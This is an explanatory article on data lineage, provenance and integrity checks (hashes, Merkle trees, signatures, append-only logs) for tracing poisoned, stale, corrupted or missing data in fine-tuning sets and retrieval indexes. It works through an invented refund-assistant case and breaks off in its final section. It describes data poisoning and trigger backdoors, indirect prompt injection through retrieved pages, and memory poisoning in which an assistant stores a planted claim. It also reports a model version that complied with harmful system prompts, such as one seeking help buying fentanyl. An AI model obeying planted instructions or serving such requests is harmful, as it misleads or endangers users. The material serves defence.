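# Data lineage and pipeline integrity checks for finding poisoned or stale data in fine-tuning sets and retrieval indexes

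## How data reaches a model and how it goes wrong

Data lineage is the chain of sources and processing steps that links a piece of data to everything made from it. Teams that run language models record lineage so they can trace a wrong answer back to the file, web page or vendor delivery behind it. They combine these records with integrity checks, which test whether data has changed since it was recorded or approved.

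A model gets most of its ability from pretraining, a long first phase of training on an enormous body of text, much of it from the public internet. An organisation that deploys the model can then add its own data in two ways. The first is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples and changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The second is a retrieval index, a searchable store of text passages. The system fetches passages from the index and gives them to the model with the user's question, without changing the weights. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

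### From examples to weights

To build a fine-tuning set, a team first collects examples by having staff write them, buying them from a vendor, downloading a public dataset, or exporting old customer conversations. Cleaning scripts then remove duplicates, strip out formatting and personal details, and discard unreadable records. For a chat assistant, each finished example pairs a request with a good answer. At the labelling step, people write or correct these answers, though increasingly another model generates them. Next, the team decides how much of each source to include and mixes them.

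Training begins only after this. The training program runs the model on each request, compares its predictions with the example's answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more probable. Many developers also have people compare pairs of answers, then train the model further to make the preferred kind more likely.

Data collection, model training and application development often happen at different organisations, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The team that builds the application may never see how the data was collected.

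### From documents to answers

The retrieval route also begins with collection, usually of whole documents: policies, manuals, help pages, support tickets. A program splits each document into chunks, which are passages stored as single entries. *LLM08 Vector Embedding Weaknesses*, a security guide, gives a typical chunk length of 200 to 1,000 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. A separate model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The database stores the embedding, the text and, if the team planned for it, the source and date.

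For each question, the system computes an embedding, finds the chunks with the nearest embeddings (five, say), and pastes them into the model's prompt. The rest of the index has no effect on the answer, so a bad chunk can go unnoticed for months until somebody asks a question whose embedding is close to that chunk's.

### What stays behind

Each entry in a retrieval index remains a separate item, so a team that finds a bad chunk can delete it, and later searches will not return it. For this reason, OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025), an entry in a widely used list of security risks, advises developers to keep user-supplied information in a vector database (a store of embeddings), where they can adjust it without retraining the model. Deleting one chunk may not remove all the bad text, because neighbouring chunks often overlap and the same paragraph may appear in several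 documents. Removing the original document from a website also leaves its chunks in the index unless the pipeline passes the deletion on.

A record can't simply be deleted from a model's weights. Each training example shifts many weights by tiny amounts, and later examples shift the same weights again, so no part of the result belongs to any single record. Vassilev and colleagues divide methods for removing data, known as machine unlearning, into exact and approximate. Exact unlearning means retraining without the data, either from scratch or from a saved earlier state of the model. Approximate unlearning adjusts the weights to cancel the data's influence. It takes less computation but gives weaker guarantees, and researchers have extracted data from models that had supposedly unlearned it.

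Data can also pass from the retrieval index into the fine-tuning set. If a team uses a model to write fine-tuning examples from the documents in its index, an error in one document ends up in the weights and remains there after the chunk is deleted from the index.

### Four faults

**Poisoned data** is data that someone deliberately added or altered to change what a model says or does. The attacker may want worse answers in general, a particular answer on one subject, or a backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase.

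Published definitions of data poisoning differ in scope. Vassilev and colleagues define it as an adversary controlling part of the training data, which excludes retrieval indexes. OWASP includes the manipulation of pretraining, fine-tuning or embedding data, so its definition better fits a team that uses both fine-tuning and retrieval. But OWASP's examples of the risk include unverified training data and users who unknowingly submit confidential material, neither of which requires malicious intent. A team that calls all of these poisoning can't distinguish attacks from carelessness.

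**Stale data** was correct when someone recorded it, but its source has since replaced, withdrawn or deleted it. The fault arises because the copy stayed the same while the source changed. A team can measure how stale the data is in days or missed revisions.

**Corrupted data** is data that a processing step damaged by accident, for example by garbling characters or swapping columns. Lost context is harder to spot, because the remaining text is genuine and reads well even though its meaning has changed. Anthropic's 2025 system card (a report on testing and safety) for its Claude Opus 4 model describes such a case. An early version of the model sometimes referred to Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company from experiments in an earlier Anthropic paper. About 150,000 published transcripts of those experiments had entered the pretraining data without their system prompts, the opening instructions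 that explained the fictional setting. Anthropic believes that this taught the model to make up the missing instructions.

The repair also shows that the effects of training data are hard to remove from a model's weights. Anthropic trained the model further on prompts from the paper, paired with answers based on the behaviour of an older model that the transcripts had not influenced. This removed most, but not all, of the unwanted behaviour.

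**Missing data** is data that the team meant to include but that is not there. In an example from the same system card, early versions of Claude Opus 4 complied with system prompts that asked for plainly harmful things, including help with buying fentanyl on the dark web. Anthropic found that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts. It does not think the omission was the sole cause, and the remedy took several different changes to the fine-tuning, so the case is limited evidence of what one missing dataset can do. But it is good evidence that a well-resourced developer can lose a dataset and learn of it only from the model's behaviour. Checking each record in that training set for errors would not have revealed the omission.

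### Prompt injection, ordinary error and drift

Prompt injection attacks the model's input. An application puts its own instructions and other people's text into one prompt, and the model has no separate channel for each, so an attacker can write text that works as an instruction. Typing such text into a chat window doesn't poison any data, because the text isn't stored in a dataset or index afterwards.

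Data poisoning and prompt injection are harder to distinguish when the text arrives through a retrieval index. A planted page can give a false refund period, or it can order the model to ignore its instructions. Vassilev and colleagues classify knowledge base poisoning as indirect prompt injection because both require the attacker to control a resource that the model will read. OWASP's list instead has separate entries for prompt injection, data and model poisoning, and vector and embedding weaknesses, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP published this edition on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

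Cleanup depends on whether the text persists in a store the team controls. If it does, the text is poisoned data, even if it contains an injected command, and the team can look for the entry and delete it.

Assistants with long-term memory are a borderline case, because text that arrives as an indirect prompt injection can be stored as a poisoned record. The effect of a prompt injection typically ends with the conversation, as a security specialist explains in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, but a planted memory may come back weeks later. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* recounts a scenario from the security company Forcepoint in which an assistant reads a web page with hidden text naming a certain firm as the official provider of emergency travel bookings. The assistant stores the claim as a fact and recommends the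 firm a month later, when the user's flight falls through.

Ordinary error covers two situations that look the same in the model's output. A source can be wrong even though nobody intended it and no processing step introduced the error. Or the data can be right and the model can still produce a wrong answer from it, for instance by combining two passages about different products. Data checks cannot catch this second kind of error.

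Drift is a change over time in the statistical make-up of data, whether or not anyone intends it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with partner agencies in four countries, suggests as a rule of thumb that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. One of the guidance's own examples of a cause of drift doesn't fit this rule. When an upstream system switches from miles to kilometres, every distance is multiplied by about 1.6 at once, without any attack. If the downstream program still reads the figures as miles, the data is corrupted, and the drift is only a statistical symptom of that corruption.

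The rule can also fail in the other direction. IT Pro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports research showing that about 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, and adding so few may leave the statistics of a large dataset almost unchanged. Drift is best treated as a measurement that needs explaining rather than as a fault.

### Hard cases

Suppose a volunteer writes on a product forum that the warranty covers water damage, mistakenly believing that it does. Her page is an ordinary error. It isn't poisoned, because she wasn't trying to influence a model, or stale, because it was never correct, and the crawler copied it faithfully. If a competitor posted the same sentence to mislead support assistants, that page would be poisoned. NSA warns that third-party data may be inaccurate by accident or by malice. The wording is the same in both cases, so evidence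 about intent has to come from provenance, the record of where an item came from, who made it and when. Until that evidence turns up, an investigator can say only that the page is false.

When a company replaces a policy, the old copy in the index becomes stale when the new policy takes effect. If the company announced the change yesterday but it applies from next month, the old text is still correct today. Even after the change, the old text may be the right answer for a customer who bought under the old terms. Staleness therefore depends on the question as well as the document, and a team that deletes every superseded page can create missing data.

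Suppose someone jokes on a forum that a night in the freezer will speed up a slow laptop. The post is not poisoned data, because its author meant to amuse people. If the forum filed it under a heading such as "worst advice ever" and the crawler kept only the body of the post, the data is corrupted, because processing removed the sign that it was a joke. If there never was such a sign, the false statement is an ordinary error as far as the dataset goes. The same post would be poison if someone published it in the hope that future models would absorb the false claim. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who discuss publishing corrupted material with that aim.

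If an import script skips one of four files because of an unexpected file extension, then reports success, the training set is missing data. If a manager had excluded the same file for low quality, the training set would be identical, but nothing would be wrong with it. Data is therefore missing only relative to some statement of what the dataset should contain. An attacker can exploit the lack of such a statement by deleting examples. IT Pro counts erasing part of a dataset as a form of manipulation, and deliberately deleting the right examples is poisoning under any definition based on intent, even though it leaves no bad records for a scan to find.

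### An invented case: the refund assistant

In this invented example, a company sells household appliances online and runs a support assistant. It has fine-tuned the underlying model on 50,000 examples: 12,000 that its staff wrote, 20,000 from a vendor, 10,000 from a public dataset, and 8,000 that another model generated. The assistant also draws on a retrieval index of 200,000 chunks from policies, help pages, product manuals and past support tickets.

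The company gives refunds within 30 days of delivery. For months the assistant gets this right. Then it begins to tell some customers, though not all, that they have 60 days. The team can think of a good many explanations:

- The index still holds a chunk from an earlier policy that allowed 60 days.
- The model that generated the 8,000 examples worked from that earlier policy, so the old figure is in the weights even if the index is up to date.
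- Someone planted a false help page, or wrote a support ticket in the expectation that the company would index it.
- Someone planted false refund answers in the vendor's examples or the public ones, perhaps with a trigger, which would explain why only some customers see the wrong figure.
- The program that splits documents cut a sentence about 60 days away from the heading that limits it to business customers.
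- The current policy page never reached the index, or the staff-written refund examples dropped out of the latest fine-tuning run.
- An employee misread the policy and wrote the wrong figure into several examples in good faith.
- Some customers paste in text from a website that contains instructions to the assistant.
- Customers have started asking about a new product range, which neither the examples nor the index covers well.
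- All the data is correct, and the model misreads it.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. If the team deletes an old policy chunk and the model keeps giving the 60-day answer, the chunk may still have been a cause, because the fine-tuning examples could have taught the model the same figure.

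## Recording where data came from and what was done to it

Most of the explanations for the 60-day refund answer involve different sources, such as an old policy, a vendor's delivery or a support ticket. To test them, the team has to know which of these sources fed the model or the index. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) warned in *Data Provenance* that this information typically disappears when people copy, transcribe or transform a database, and preparing data for a language model consists almost entirely of those steps.

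### Where, why and how

Database researchers have precisely defined provenance for queries, which select and combine rows from tables. *Why and Where* (Buneman et al., 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance. A value's where-provenance is the location in the source from which the query extracted it, and its why-provenance is the source data that influenced whether the value exists in the output.

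Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, illustrate the difference between where-provenance and why-provenance with a travel website. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A query returns the name and number of every agency that offers a boat tour. One agency, BayTours, offers two. The where-provenance of its phone number in the answer is a single cell of the agency table. The why-provenance of its whole row in the answer is a set of witnesses, each a set of source rows sufficient to produce that row. Here the witnesses are {t₁, t₅} and {t₁, t₆}, where t₁ is the agency's row and t₅ and t₆ are its two boat tours.

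In this literature, "lineage" can mean just the set of all input rows that contributed to an output row, here {t₁, t₅, t₆}, rather than the whole chain of sources and steps. For an operation on several tables, the lineage of an output row t is the largest choice of subsets, one from each table, that meets two conditions. First, running the operation on those subsets alone must produce exactly t. Second, the operation must still produce something if any one subset is replaced with any single row from it.

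The flat set doesn't show that either boat tour would have been enough, which matters when a team wants to remove data. Suppose the vendor's examples and the public dataset both contain the same wrong refund answer, and the cleaning script keeps one copy. The why-provenance of that copy is {{v}, {p}}, where v is the vendor's row and p is the public one. If the team deletes only v and rebuilds the training set, the wrong answer remains because p also produces it. The answer disappears only when the team has deleted at least one row from every witness, which here means deleting both v and p.

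A third notion, how-provenance, represents the combination as an algebraic expression that multiplies rows used together and adds alternatives. The BayTours row becomes t₁·t₅ + t₁·t₆, and the duplicated refund answer becomes v + p.

Under the rules that Cheney and colleagues list, when a query subtracts one table from another, the lineage of each surviving row includes the entire subtracted table. An example that passed a blocklist therefore has the blocklist in its lineage, and a team that doesn't record which version of the list it used can't explain why the example survived. Under the same rules, when a query computes a total for a group, the lineage of the total is every row in the group. Similarly, all 50,000 examples contribute to the refund assistant's weights, so by this definition the model's lineage is the whole training set. This lineage is correct but of little help to someone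 looking for the source of one wrong answer.

Provenance also depends on how the programmer wrote the query. The name of another agency, HarborCruz, appears in both tables, and two versions of the query that always return identical answers can copy the name from different tables. An engineer who tidies up a script may thus change the provenance of its output without changing the output, so a complete record includes the version of the code.

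### Entities, activities and agents

Most pipelines mix queries with scripts, manual edits and training runs, for which nobody has rules as exact as those for queries. *PROV-DM*, a data model from the web standards consortium W3C, is looser and covers all of them. W3C published it on 30 April 2013 as one of twelve documents on provenance, according to the metadata organisation Dublin Core.

The model has three basic types. An entity is a thing with a history, such as a file, a dataset or a trained model. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities, such as a cleaning run. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that is responsible for an entity or an activity. A record can also link an entity directly to the one it was derived from, which is useful when nobody knows what activity connected them.

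In the refund assistant's case, a vendor delivery is an entity, the run that mixed it with other examples is an activity, and the vendor and the engineer who started the run are agents. If the engineer later corrects ten rows, the corrected file is a new entity derived from the old one. Teams often overwrite the old file instead, so the record points to a file that no longer matches the data used in training.

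### Capturing the graph

These entities and activities form a graph, with arrows from sources to what people or programs made from them. Few teams draw it by hand. OpenLineage, an open standard, defines messages that a data-processing job sends when it starts and finishes. Each message contains an identifier for the run, the job's name, and the names of the datasets it read and wrote. A collecting service joins the messages wherever one job's output is another job's input. The service matches datasets by name, so if one job uses a short file name and the next uses the full storage path for the same file, the graph won't connect the two jobs. A script run on a laptop sends no messages unless someone has set it up to.

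The messages identify a dataset, but its contents may change from week to week. Dataset versioning gives each state of the data its own identifier. DVC, for example, stores a small text file with a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the data) next to the team's code and keeps the data elsewhere. Run-tracking tools such as MLflow record the settings, code version and resulting model of each training run. The team still has to make sure that the run record includes the dataset version, or it won't know which version of the data it used to train the model.

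Cheney and colleagues distinguish eager from lazy ways of computing provenance. An eager system carries extra annotations through every step, which slows processing and takes up storage. A lazy system adds nothing during processing and works out provenance on request from the source, the output and the program that connects them, so it fails if the source is gone. A team that relies on the lazy method for outside data risks losing the source before it needs to investigate a problem, because vendors withdraw deliveries, websites change and privacy rules require deletion.

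The team also has to choose how much detail to record. The table is based on the assumption that the vendor delivered its 20,000 examples in ten batches of 2,000.

| Level | Entries for the refund assistant | A question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 4 fine-tuning sources | Did the vendor's data go into this model? | Which delivery |
| File | 10 vendor batches, plus the other sources' files | Did batch 7 go in? | Which rows of the mixed set came from it |
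| Record | 50,000 examples | Which examples came from batch 7? | Which part of a long example came from where |
| Chunk | 200,000 index entries | Which entries came from this policy page? | Whether the page itself was right |

At 200 bytes per entry, the 250,000 records and chunks need only about 50 megabytes of storage. Engineering time is the larger burden, because every script has to pass identifiers along and one script that drops them can lose them for everything downstream. Chunks need the most upkeep, since splitting the documents at a different length replaces every chunk's entry. Dataset-level capture takes much less work, and it may be the only practical choice for some steps when a developer pretrains on billions of web pages.

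### Queries in both directions

A small graph of the refund assistant might contain these steps:

- A generation run used the old refund policy and another company's model to write the 8,000 generated examples.
- A mixing run combined those with the staff examples, the ten vendor batches and the public dataset, and produced version 4 of the training set.
- A training run used version 4 and a base model to produce the support assistant's model. A second training run used them to produce a model that drafts emails.
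- An editor turned 300 answers from vendor batch 7 into help pages.
- A splitting run turned the help pages, policies, manuals and tickets into the retrieval index.

A backward query starts from a result and follows the arrows to its sources. The first step back from the support model reaches version 4 and the base model. The second reaches the staff examples, vendor batches, public dataset and generated examples, and the third reaches the old refund policy. The training program never opened the policy file, so a list of its inputs would not have included the file. The graph gives the team a reason to examine the generated examples, but it doesn't show that they caused the wrong answer.

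A forward query follows the arrows the other way, from a source to everything made from it. Suppose the vendor reports that batch 7 contains errors. The query returns the training set, both models (including the email model, which nobody had complained about), the 300 help pages and the index. If the company tracked lineage only by dataset, the query returns all 200,000 chunks in the index. With chunk-level records, it returns only the 340 or so that came from those help pages, which one person can check in a few days.

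Suppose the mixing script joined all the sources into one file, shuffled the rows and dropped the column that recorded each row's source. The forward query still finds both models, because the job messages show that batch 7 went into the training set, but it can't identify the 2,000 rows to inspect. If the company kept the original delivery, it can search the training set for the text of each delivered row. Exact matching will miss the rows that the cleaning script altered, and approximate matching will also return similar rows from other batches. If the delivery is gone, the safe remedy is to rebuild the set from the other three sources and lose 18,000 vendor examples that may have been good.

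Deduplication causes a less visible failure. If the script keeps one copy of an example that appeared in both batch 7 and the public dataset, and labels it "public", a forward query from batch 7 misses it. To prevent this, a pipeline can give each record an identifier before any processing. A merged record then keeps the identifiers of all the records it came from, and each piece of a split document keeps the identifier of the original document.

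### Reconstructing ancestry after the fact

The company's graph stops at the public dataset, but that dataset's publisher may have assembled it from other datasets, whose publishers had done the same. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) tried to recover this history for datasets that developers use after pretraining in *Tracing the Roots*. They began with 83 popular text datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and used language models to read their documentation.

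Each model had a narrow task. One read a dataset's description page and looked for linked papers, code repositories and blog posts. Others fetched and summarized these. Another group listed the dataset's sources, with instructions to exclude datasets that the documentation mentioned only for comparison or testing. For each source, it recorded how the dataset was derived from it, the supporting evidence and a level of confidence. A last model merged duplicates, matched informal names to Hugging Face identifiers and removed links in which the source was newer than the dataset supposedly made from it. The sources then joined the queue, and the process was repeated for each one.

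The resulting graph contained 430 datasets and 971 links. Mathematics datasets had deeper lineages than general ones, with an average depth of 2.92 compared with 1.05. Nineteen datasets in the graph drew directly on the same collection of competition problems.

The graph's accuracy is hard to judge because Li and colleagues report neither the share of accepted links that are correct nor the share of true links that the system found. People reviewed the links to which the models had assigned low confidence, so confident mistakes would have escaped review. At least one date in the results is wrong: the release of FineWeb, a large web-text dataset, is listed as September 2021, but Hugging Face released it in 2024. Since the system deletes links based on dates, errors like this can remove a dataset's true ancestors. The recorded kinds of derivation are even less certain. Where the documentation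 said only that a dataset was "based on" another, the system guessed the kind from context or recorded a direct copy by default.

The findings about shared content are better supported because the researchers checked them against the data. They hashed complete examples and looked for exact duplicates that had arrived by more than one route. In 17 of the 83 datasets, more than 1% of the content was redundant. The highest share was 46.48%, in open-instruct-v1, which included both self_instruct and Alpaca, a dataset that itself drew on self_instruct. If the refund assistant's vendor data and public data shared a source in this way, agreement between them would be no evidence that either is right.

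They also traced benchmark contamination, in which test questions end up in training data and inflate models' scores on the test. They found it in 19 datasets across five benchmarks. Caco-1.3M contained 1,672 of the 4,406 problems (37.95%) in Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The problems came from two datasets used to build Caco-1.3M, which already contained 79.48% and 57.97% of the benchmark.

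Li and colleagues present lineage as a way to find contamination without scanning everything, and it did narrow the search. But the percentages came from matching the text, and a path in the graph doesn't guarantee that any data travelled along it. They trace a route from TheoremQA, another benchmark, through four intermediate datasets to ScaleDiff-Math, but they list no contamination rate for ScaleDiff-Math. Exact matching misses questions that somebody reworded on the way, while lineage can still connect a rewritten dataset to its origin if someone documented the link. Lineage can't recover a source that a dataset's creators concealed or forgot to mention.

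### Auditing a finished model

When the documentation is missing or false, an auditor can still look for traces of the data in the model's output. Two recent audits do this only by sending prompts and reading the replies, but they make opposite assumptions about the developer.

*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for document owners to check whether a model was fine-tuned on their documents. Before releasing the documents, the owner inserts invisible Unicode characters among the words. Each mark has two parts, a cue and a reply, which mostly sit in separate passages. To audit a model, the owner sends it passages containing the cue and checks whether its output contains the matching reply. A model that never saw the marked documents has almost no chance of producing that reply. The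 method assumes that the developer applies ordinary cleaning but does not try to hide anything.

A statistical test limits false accusations. The owner picks one mark at random from K candidates and leaves the others unused. At the audit, the owner scores all K, and the chosen mark must rank among the top k before the owner claims that the developer used the documents. The false positive rate is then at most k/K. With 100 candidates, it is at most 1% if the chosen mark must rank first.

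In the main experiments, which usually marked 40 of 1,000 documents, the method detected 29 of the 30 marks in use (96.7%), missing one in a set of news articles. The unused marks produced no replies in more than 100,000 attempts. Detection depended more on the number of marked documents than on their share of the training set. With blog posts, recall of the mark was near zero for much smaller collections and rose sharply at about 40 documents for one model and 60 for the other.

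A developer who knows about the marks can strip out the invisible characters with a simple filter. The audit would then miss real use of the data, but the filtering wouldn't lead to false accusations. The researchers tested fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and make no claim about pretraining. The marks also amount to a backdoor triggered by the cue, so a team that screens its data for poison has good reason to remove them.

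*Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assumes a hostile developer and a data owner who didn't mark the data. The developer may train on only part of the stolen data, paraphrase it, or train one model on it and use that model to train another. The audit relies on the idea that a model can't benefit from specialised data without picking up some of its typical content and vocabulary.

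The auditor starts with almost empty prompts, so that they don't suggest the answer, and then makes new prompts from altered versions of the replies. The replies form a sample of what the model tends to write. The auditor compares this sample with the owner's data using the score m / e^(kγ), where m measures similarity of meaning, γ measures the difference in characteristic word use, and k sets the weight of that difference. A score reliably above 0.5 counts as evidence that the owner's data was used.

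Huang and colleagues report a true positive rate of 95.62% and a false positive rate of 4.38% across medical and legal datasets. These rates are averages over a range of thresholds in which the method worked well. The researchers set the thresholds after seeing how scores separated on the same datasets, so the method could perform worse on new data. The comparisons were also fairly easy. One tested whether a model had learned from Delaware or Arizona court rulings, and the states' names were among the most distinctive words. In another test, the researchers trained a model on one quarter Delaware rulings and three quarters Arizona rulings. It scored 0.659 against Delaware rulings and 0.647 against Arizona ones, so a score against one source doesn't measure that source's share of the training data.

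The researchers acknowledge that the evidence weakens when the owner's data is a small part of the mix or closely resembles other data. Vendor batch 7 has both problems, since it makes up 4% of the refund assistant's training set and probably reads much like the other nine batches. The prompts that reveal the fingerprint also brought out personal information from the training data, which is a privacy risk.

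These audits work without the developer's help, unlike methods in which developers train a model to name its sources. They suit a company that suspects a rival of training on its support tickets. The refund team already knows which sources it used, and neither audit can trace the 60-day figure to a particular one.

### When a model wrote the data

The definitions are harder to apply to the 8,000 generated examples. A generated sentence usually has no where-provenance, because the model composed it rather than copying it from a particular place. It does have something like why-provenance, which consists of the model, the prompt, any document pasted into the prompt, and the settings that control randomness. In how-provenance, this is the product document · prompt · model, because changing any of them could have produced a different example.

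*Tracing the Roots* distinguishes several ways of making data with a model. In what it calls distillation, the questions stay the same and a stronger model writes new answers. In synthetic generation, a model uses existing data as a seed for new questions and answers. The distinction matters for tracing faults, because distillation should remove errors in the original answers but would keep flawed questions. In synthetic generation, an error in the seed could affect both the new questions and the new answers.

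The record should also include filters. If the team generated 20,000 examples and a second model discarded 12,000, that second model influenced the training set too. Suppose it was instructed to reject answers that conflicted with the company's refund policy, but someone had given it the old policy. It would have discarded the correct 30-day answers and kept the wrong ones, and nobody could discover this from the surviving examples alone.

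PROV can describe the model that generated a text as a software agent that bears some responsibility for the text, or as an entity that the generation run used. The second is more useful for lineage, because a backward query can continue through the entity to the data behind it. The query usually stops at the model, though, because few commercial developers publish a full list of their training data. The team should still record the exact model version and keep the outputs, because the provider may change or retire the model, and a second run would then not reproduce the text.

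If the refund team stored each example with the identifiers of the documents in its prompt, a forward query from the old policy would find every example that the policy could have influenced. Without those identifiers, the team would have to search for "60 days", which would miss an answer that says "two months".

Some examples have mixed authorship, as when an employee corrects half of a generated answer. Labeling the result either "staff-written" or "model-generated" leaves out one of the contributors. The record can instead list the corrected answer as a new entity derived from the generated one, with the employee as the agent responsible for the edit.

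### Who writes the record

The main objection to lineage records is that they are only as reliable as whoever writes them. A vendor can claim that medical graduates wrote its examples when a cheap model did. An employee can enter the wrong version number, and an attacker who can alter the data may also be able to alter its record.

Automatic capture is a good way to prevent honest mistakes, because a training program that logs the files it opens doesn't rely on anyone's memory. Separating duties helps expose deliberate false entries. If the vendor reports how many examples it sent and the company's own import job counts how many arrived, someone who falsifies one count doesn't control the other. The W3C provenance standard also lets a set of statements form a bundle with its own recorded author and history, so an investigator can see that a claim about batch 7 came from the vendor's sales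 office and not from the import job. Digital signatures can show that nobody has altered a statement since it was signed, but they can't show that it was true.

Investigators can also check a record against the data. If a vendor calls its examples original but many of them match an older public dataset word for word, the claim is probably false.

These replies work well for steps inside the company but less well where data enters it. Logging after delivery cannot establish who really wrote an example. Even so, a false statement with a name and date is more useful than none, because once the team catches it, they can run a forward query from that vendor to find what else to check.

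### Records the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these records. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, for which the EU's AI Office supplies a template. New models have had to comply since August 2025, and models on the market before then have until August 2027. Li, Eichler and colleagues doubt that the summaries will be detailed enough for rights holders to enforce their rights. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the Act also requires data governance that covers the origin of the data and steps such as labelling and cleaning. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI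 Enters Into Force* (2026). A shop's refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk. A bill of materials, which lists a product's components, is a more general kind of record. Two software formats for these bills, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for models and datasets, and OWASP recommends CycloneDX for tracking where data came from. The AI Act doesn't prescribe either format. A typical bill of materials lists whole datasets, so a team could use it to confirm that the vendor's data went into the refund assistant, but not to identify the examples from batch 7.

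## Checking that data has not been changed

A lineage record can show that vendor batch 7 went into version 4 of the refund assistant's training set, but the team needs an integrity check to confirm that the file on disk today is the one the vendor delivered.

### Four properties

People often use "integrity" to mean several things. The guidance from NSA and its partners borrows a definition from US intelligence agencies that starts with how far data can be trusted, given its provenance, its lineage and the business rules it follows. The definition narrows to the absence of unexpected changes only for data in transit. Four separate properties are easier to test. Data has integrity if it has not changed since someone recorded it, and authenticity if it comes from the person or organisation it claims to come from. It is complete if nothing that belongs in it is missing, and true if its statements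 are correct.

Suppose the vendor's writers worked from the old refund policy, so 12 of the 2,000 examples in batch 7 promise 60 days. The vendor signs the file, it arrives unaltered, and the count is right. The file has integrity, authenticity and completeness, even though 12 of its answers are false. An engineer who corrects those answers in the stored copy makes the file more accurate but breaks its integrity. If the import job stops after 1,900 rows, the data is incomplete even though every row is genuine. If someone uses a stolen vendor password to upload 2,000 good examples, only authenticity fails.

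### Hashes and manifests

A hash function produces a fingerprint of the same length however large the data is. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. If someone changes "within 30 days" to "within 60 days" in a policy file, the new hash will be completely different from the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so an attacker can't alter the file and keep its hash the same.

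Harmless changes alter the hash too. Saving a text file on another operating system may change its invisible line endings, so the hash no longer matches even though every word is the same. Teams that hash individual records therefore convert them to a standard form first, with one character encoding and a fixed order of fields. The check can't detect changes to anything this conversion removes. If the conversion strips out invisible characters, an attacker can add some without affecting the hash.

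A manifest lists every file or record in one version of a dataset with its hash. A program recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest to find changed, missing and extra files. People who can edit the data must not be able to edit the manifest, or an attacker could replace a file and its hash together.

A script that lists the contents of the training folder would not have revealed the dataset that Anthropic left out, so someone has to decide in advance what belongs on the manifest.

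### Proving that one record belongs

An auditor may want to check whether one refund answer belonged to the approved version of a dataset with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records. If the team approved a plain manifest by recording its hash, the auditor needs the whole manifest, including about 34 megabytes of record hashes, whereas with a Merkle tree she needs only 20 hashes.

To build the tree, a program hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves half as many. It repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. For four records A, B, C and D, with H as the hash function and ‖ for joining two values end to end:

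- h₁ = H(H(A) ‖ H(B))
- h₂ = H(H(C) ‖ H(D))
- root = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

To prove that C belongs to the set, the dataset holder gives the auditor C, H(D) and h₁. The auditor hashes C, joins the result with H(D) and hashes again to get h₂, then joins h₁ with h₂ and hashes the pair to get a root. If this root matches the approved root, C was in the approved version. To pass off an altered C, an attacker would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

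Each doubling of the dataset adds one hash to the proof, so four records need two hashes and 2²⁰ records need 20. Those 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, and the auditor computes 21 hashes to check the proof. For the 200,000 chunks in the refund assistant's index, a proof needs at most 18 hashes.

The tree also helps locate a change. If two versions of equal size have different roots, a program can compare the two hashes below each root, follow the branch that differs, and repeat until it reaches an altered record 20 levels down. A customer who asked for deletion might also want proof that a record is absent. If the program sorted the records by hash before building the tree, the company can prove this by producing two neighbouring entries and showing that the missing record's hash would fall between them.

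Very large files take a long time to hash. *Sentry* (2025), a system for authenticating models and datasets, concentrates on that step.

### Signatures and logs

An attacker who can replace the approved root can defeat all these checks, so the publisher signs the root with a private key that only the publisher holds. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. One signature on the root covers every record in the tree.

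A simpler method, HMAC, uses one secret key both to create a code and to check it. *Modelstamp* (2026), a tool that verifies machine-learning files before a program loads them, offers HMAC as an option. Its evaluation showed that anyone with the key can produce a valid code for replacement content, so the code can't prove to an outsider who published a file. Old codes also remain valid, so an attacker can replace a file with an earlier version and its genuine code.

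Ordinary signatures also fail to detect when someone replaces current data with an older signed version. If someone restored last year's retrieval index along with its signature, the refund assistant would return to the 60-day policy and every hash would match.

An append-only log makes such a rollback easier to catch. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. Before loading an index, a program can look up the newest approved version in the log and refuse anything older. Someone outside the company also needs to keep a copy of the log, because otherwise an administrator can rebuild the whole log unnoticed.

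Sigstore, a set of tools for signing software, records signatures in a public log. If a publisher gives one model to some users and a different one to others, people can discover the substitution by checking the log. Google (2025) argues that the log prevents this, but the log does not itself stop a publisher from making the substitution.

### What the manifest has to cover

Even if every document and training example matches its hash, a change elsewhere can produce the wrong refund answer.

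| Item | A change that could lead to the 60-day answer |
|---|---|
| Processing code | A new splitting rule separates the 60-day sentence from its "business customers" heading |
| Configuration | The setting that selects the live index points to last year's copy |
| Prompt template | Someone adds a 60-day refund period to the assistant's standing instructions |
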